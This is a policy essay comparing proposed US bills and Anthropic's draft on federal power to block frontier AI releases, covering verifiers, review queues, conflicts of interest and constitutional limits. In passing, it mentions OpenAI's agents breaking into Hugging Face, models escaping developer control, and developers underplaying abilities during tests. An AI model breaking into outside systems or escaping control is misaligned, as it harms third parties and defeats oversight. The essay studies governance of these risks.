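Federal officials have no power designed for refusing a model's release either. When Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems, it complained that the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Several proposals would replace this use of export law, but none had been enacted by early December 2026.

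Three of the proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Two rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to check developers' safety claims. The fourth proposal in this table is a draft that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress until Politico published it in October.

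| Proposal | Who examines | Who decides | Ground for stopping a model | Must approval come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | IVOs | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | The new Commerce regulator | The model lacks approval | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger | Testing must come first, and the model must meet federal standards |
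| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A court, on the government's evidence | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | No |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office summarised in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), has the most detailed public procedure. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing, after which the developer can go to court.

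Trahan issued a revised summary in November. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version contains no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July version, would not override stronger state laws. The original Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is not formally on the new bill.

The July definition of a frontier model covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excluded most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic might still have counted as a frontier developer because of some larger model, but an emergency order could apply only to a frontier model, not to the developer's smaller ones. The new regulator could raise the threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it.

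The SAFE AI Act would regulate companies' internal activities more than the other two bills. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes those powers as reserved for a "serious and immediate danger".

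Anthropic's draft is much narrower. It covers only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The argument has some merit, since the government took Fable 5 offline within hours and without going to court. Whether losing that power would be bad depends on one's view of how officials used it. Anthropic defended the draft as sensible policy it had advocated since June. After the criticism, it promised to rewrite part of the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI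 safety bill after a safety backlash*.

A Senate draft from September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### The case for each approach

Supporters of mandatory government approval argue that a competing developer loses customers by delaying a release, while other people would bear most of the harm from a disaster. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers have weakened their safety commitments over the past year, so government has to set and enforce the standards. The paper recommends requiring every frontier model to pass a substantive, transparent evaluation before public release.

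An approval law also requires a developer whose tests are inconclusive to produce better ones before launching, whereas a disclosure law lets it launch anyway. Volkswagen admitted to its emissions software when regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation. Mandatory access for evaluators would also help. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that companies now grant access at their own discretion, for one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Evaluators can therefore examine only what the company decides to show. The SAFE AI Act's stronger arrangement has a precedent in nuclear power, where the US regulator stations its own inspectors at every commercial plant.

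The case for licensed private verifiers is largely about expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the people able to test frontier models have increasingly moved to the private sector, and the government will struggle to bring them back on its pay scale. Several specialist firms could also try different methods, while a single agency might write one set of tests and keep it for years. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, argued for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The government would still license the firms and decide whether to block a model.

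There is also a political argument for verifiers. During the Fable 5 dispute, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, observed that the company and the government disagreed about whether a product was too dangerous to sell and had "no neutral way to settle it". A verifier with full access and no stake in either side could at least have established what Amazon's bypass did.

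Critics of voluntary testing tend to understate its record. Government testers found serious flaws in Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's agent, and the companies fixed them. A developer that wants to find flaws in its system will hand over internal scores, switch off safeguards and explain its doubts. If testers could block its launch, its lawyers would have reason to limit disclosure to what the law required. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation proposed a voluntary route for vetting models before deployment, partly because it was unclear what authority the president had to make vetting compulsory.

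Disclosure and liability would then pressure developers to prevent harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Customers, insurers and courts can hold a company to a framework it has published, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it even where no regulator has thought of the risk. Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. If a model causes $3 trillion of damage and its developer is worth $1 trillion, victims can recover at most a third, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer too little reason to guard against the largest risks. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy.

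The review system is also becoming less voluntary. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Capacity and delay

Any compulsory review can create a queue. Suppose a testing centre completes three reviews a month and developers submit 40 models a year. The centre reviews 36, so the backlog grows by four a year. After three years, 12 models are waiting, and the next one to arrive waits four months for its review to begin. Four months is about as long as leading open-weight models needed to catch up with closed ones on UK AISI's short hacking tasks in July. If a centre had just 10% too little capacity, an unreviewed foreign model could therefore match an American one still in the queue.

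Letting developers release a model once a testing deadline passes prevents the queue, but models can then go out without a review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, under which the agency could not block a model and the developer could release it if the tests ran late. It concluded that such a requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. In the example, either four of the year's 40 models go out without a review or the testers rush all 40.

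Hurrying a review can also do harm. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, in return for review deadlines, and reviews have become much faster. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs the agency approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The agency disputed some of their data, and another possible explanation is that difficult applications take until the deadline to review. But the result is consistent with tired reviewers rushing to meet a fixed deadline.

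Supporters of approval reply that a review can start before the model is finished. Evaluators working inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could test early versions and know the system well by the launch. Fees could pay for enough evaluators. This is a good answer for large releases but a weaker one for small updates. Developers change filters and instructions every few weeks, and if each change needed approval, an urgent security fix might have to wait for the review of a minor change, such as a new voice for the chatbot. An approval law would need a way to agree on updates in advance, similar to the plans the FDA uses.

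Private verifiers could expand faster than an agency, but they would recruit from the same small group of experts. If three firms and the government compete for the 200 people who can do this work, licensing a fourth firm does not increase the number of experts.

### Political interference and secret criteria

Whoever can refuse releases could use that power to punish a company or favour its rival. The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would both give the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss. The administration showed how this might go wrong when it took Fable 5 offline with a directive that, according to Anthropic, did not identify the flaw.

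The usual reply is that informal power is worse. Officials acted against Fable 5 under an export law that had no test for AI models and no deadline. The July FRONTIER Act would have required officials to state the basis for an order, set conditions for lifting it and an expiry date, and report to Congress. It would also have barred federal officials from using any other authority to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause might not have prevented the Fable 5 directive, because officials could have described their concern as foreign access to American technology instead.

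Rules like these make abuse easier to expose, but they only work against abusive refusals. If the president's friends owned an AI company, the more likely abuse would be a quick approval for a model that had done badly, and no developer would go to court to challenge its own approval. Publishing the reasons for approvals as well as refusals would help. An independent commission whose members the president could not easily remove would also help, if the Supreme Court still allows such commissions when Congress creates it.

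Licensed verifiers offer partial protection, because a Secretary who overruled one would have to contradict a written report. But the same government could threaten to revoke the verifier's licence.

Secrecy makes all of this harder to detect. The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models is classified, and the Federation of American Scientists says the executive order gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early. The good reasons for hiding test questions don't apply to the pass mark. A developer that knows its model must score below 20% on an unseen hacking test can do little with that figure except make the model less dangerous or try less hard to draw out its abilities during the test. The second possibility is a reason for evaluators to run the test themselves.

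### Who pays the examiner

The July FRONTIER Act would have required developers to hire an IVO of their choice only if they had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Anthropic's draft also lets developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment doesn't depend on the results.

That condition prevents the crudest arrangement but still allows the more common one, in which a critical report can lose the evaluator future work. An evaluator with a contract worth $10 million a year gets this year's fee even if its report is damning, but it may then lose the next four years' fees, worth $40 million, without any written term linking the loss to the report. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly after researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked their work.

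Freedman replies that verifiers should be accountable for what happens after they approve a system. That could work for frequent harms, because a lenient verifier would soon build up a bad record. It would work much less well for catastrophes, because a verifier could earn good fees approving reckless developers for a decade before anything terrible happened. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act even gave verifiers a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Few firms would want the work without some protection, since one error could bankrupt them, but too much protection would leave them with little to lose if they approved an unsafe system.

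Under the July bill, Congress's audit office would report each year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry. These reports would be useful, but they would come after the contracts had been signed. Assigning verifiers, as in Gujarat, would address the conflict of interest more directly. It would also fit easily into a licensing law, because the government would already have a list of qualified firms.

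A government tester doesn't depend on the developer's fees, but its staff may hope for a job at the company, which can pay several times as much. Rules on cooling-off periods reduce this conflict of interest but also make the government job less attractive.

### Large companies, small companies and open weights

According to CSIS, OpenAI called for licensing powerful models in 2023. Anthropic has now drafted a bill. Critics reasonably suspect that established companies support rules their competitors can't afford to follow.

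The bills mainly use thresholds to prevent the cost of mandatory review from keeping smaller developers out. If an outside review cost $5 million, it would be 0.05% of the smallest three-year budget that would have required an IVO under the July FRONTIER Act, too little to keep out any developer covered by the requirement. The requirement wouldn't have applied to a start-up with a few million dollars.

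Spending thresholds can miss dangerous models, because a company could build one cheaply by training on a stronger model's answers. The people most worried about incumbents want high thresholds, while those most worried about clearing unsafe models want low ones based on ability. The previous section's compromise, a short test for every model above a low limit, would partly satisfy both groups.

Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint. A regulator might approve a closed model on condition that its filters stay on and the developer reports misuse. A developer that publishes weights can't promise either. An approval rule could thus favour companies that sell access over those that give models away, even when the models have the same abilities. The reply is that open release is riskier, since nobody can recall published weights. But refusing American open models would hurt their developers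 and do little to reduce the risk while people can still download Chinese models of similar ability. A sensible regulator would compare each open model with what is already available, and be strict only about abilities that would be new.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

American courts are most suspicious of laws that make people ask permission before they speak, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. Opponents of licensing argue that publishing a model is speech too. Their best precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code could be protected speech and that requiring a licence to export it was an unlawful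 prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding.

Supporters of licensing reply that a model performs functions as well as expressing ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban targeted what the program did. Model weights look more like a working device than source code does, since no one can read them to learn an idea. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

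Whether a mandatory approval law survived in an American court would probably depend heavily on its design. A rule about whether a model can break into a power station targets a function rather than speech, but a rule about whether its answers are politically acceptable, as in much of China's standard, would almost certainly fail. Procedure also matters. When Maryland required approval for films, the Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a censor had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge.

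By that measure, Anthropic's draft is legally the safest of the four proposals, because the government would have to convince a court. The July FRONTIER Act put the burden of proof on the Secretary and set short time limits, though the developer had to bring the challenge. The MONITOR Act seems the most open to a legal challenge, because it would require permission for every covered model before anyone had found a danger in it. Its defenders could point out that drugs and aircraft also need approval, and that this isn't considered censorship. That comparison would be much weaker if courts saw a model as a publication rather than a product.

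Other constitutional objections are easier to answer. The Foundation for American Innovation raised the problem that a president can't create a compulsory licence without authority from Congress or the Constitution, but a statute would provide that authority. Courts also object when a law hands government power to private parties. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, the verifiers would only refer a model to the Secretary, who would decide.

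### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Much of this argument is about things that somebody could measure. Nobody knows how often paid AI evaluators go easy on their clients, but a government could find out by assigning some evaluators at random and repeating their tests. The length of the review queue depends on the number of staff and submissions. Developers might share less with testers who could block a release, and Britain and the United States could check this by comparing what testers received before and after a change in the law.

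The chance of a disaster is a factual question too, although much harder to settle. Suppose compulsory review costs society $20 billion a year in delayed benefits and would prevent a quarter of all disasters, each costing $1 trillion. It breaks even when the yearly chance of a disaster, p, satisfies

0.25 × p × $1 trillion = $20 billion

which gives p = 8%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should oppose this review and someone who puts it at 20% should support it, even if they care equally about safety. If better tests let the review prevent half of all disasters, the break-even chance falls to 4%.

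People who agree on every number can still disagree about how to weigh them, and they can't settle that disagreement with a benchmark. One may think that an irreversible disaster should count for more than its dollar cost, and so accept the review at a 2% chance. Another may object that delay also kills people, for instance if a model would have helped doctors find a treatment months earlier.

The effect of this choice is clearest when test results are inconclusive, as they often will be. Under the MONITOR Act, a model without approval stays off the market, so inconclusive results delay releases and keep out some models that are safe. The FRONTIER Act lets the model go on sale unless someone shows an imminent danger, which means more unsafe models would be released. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also asked verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic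 risk. An engineer can estimate parts of each, but deciding how many lives or dollars of benefit justify a given risk of catastrophe is a political choice, and the bill would have left the first decision to a private firm hired by the developer.
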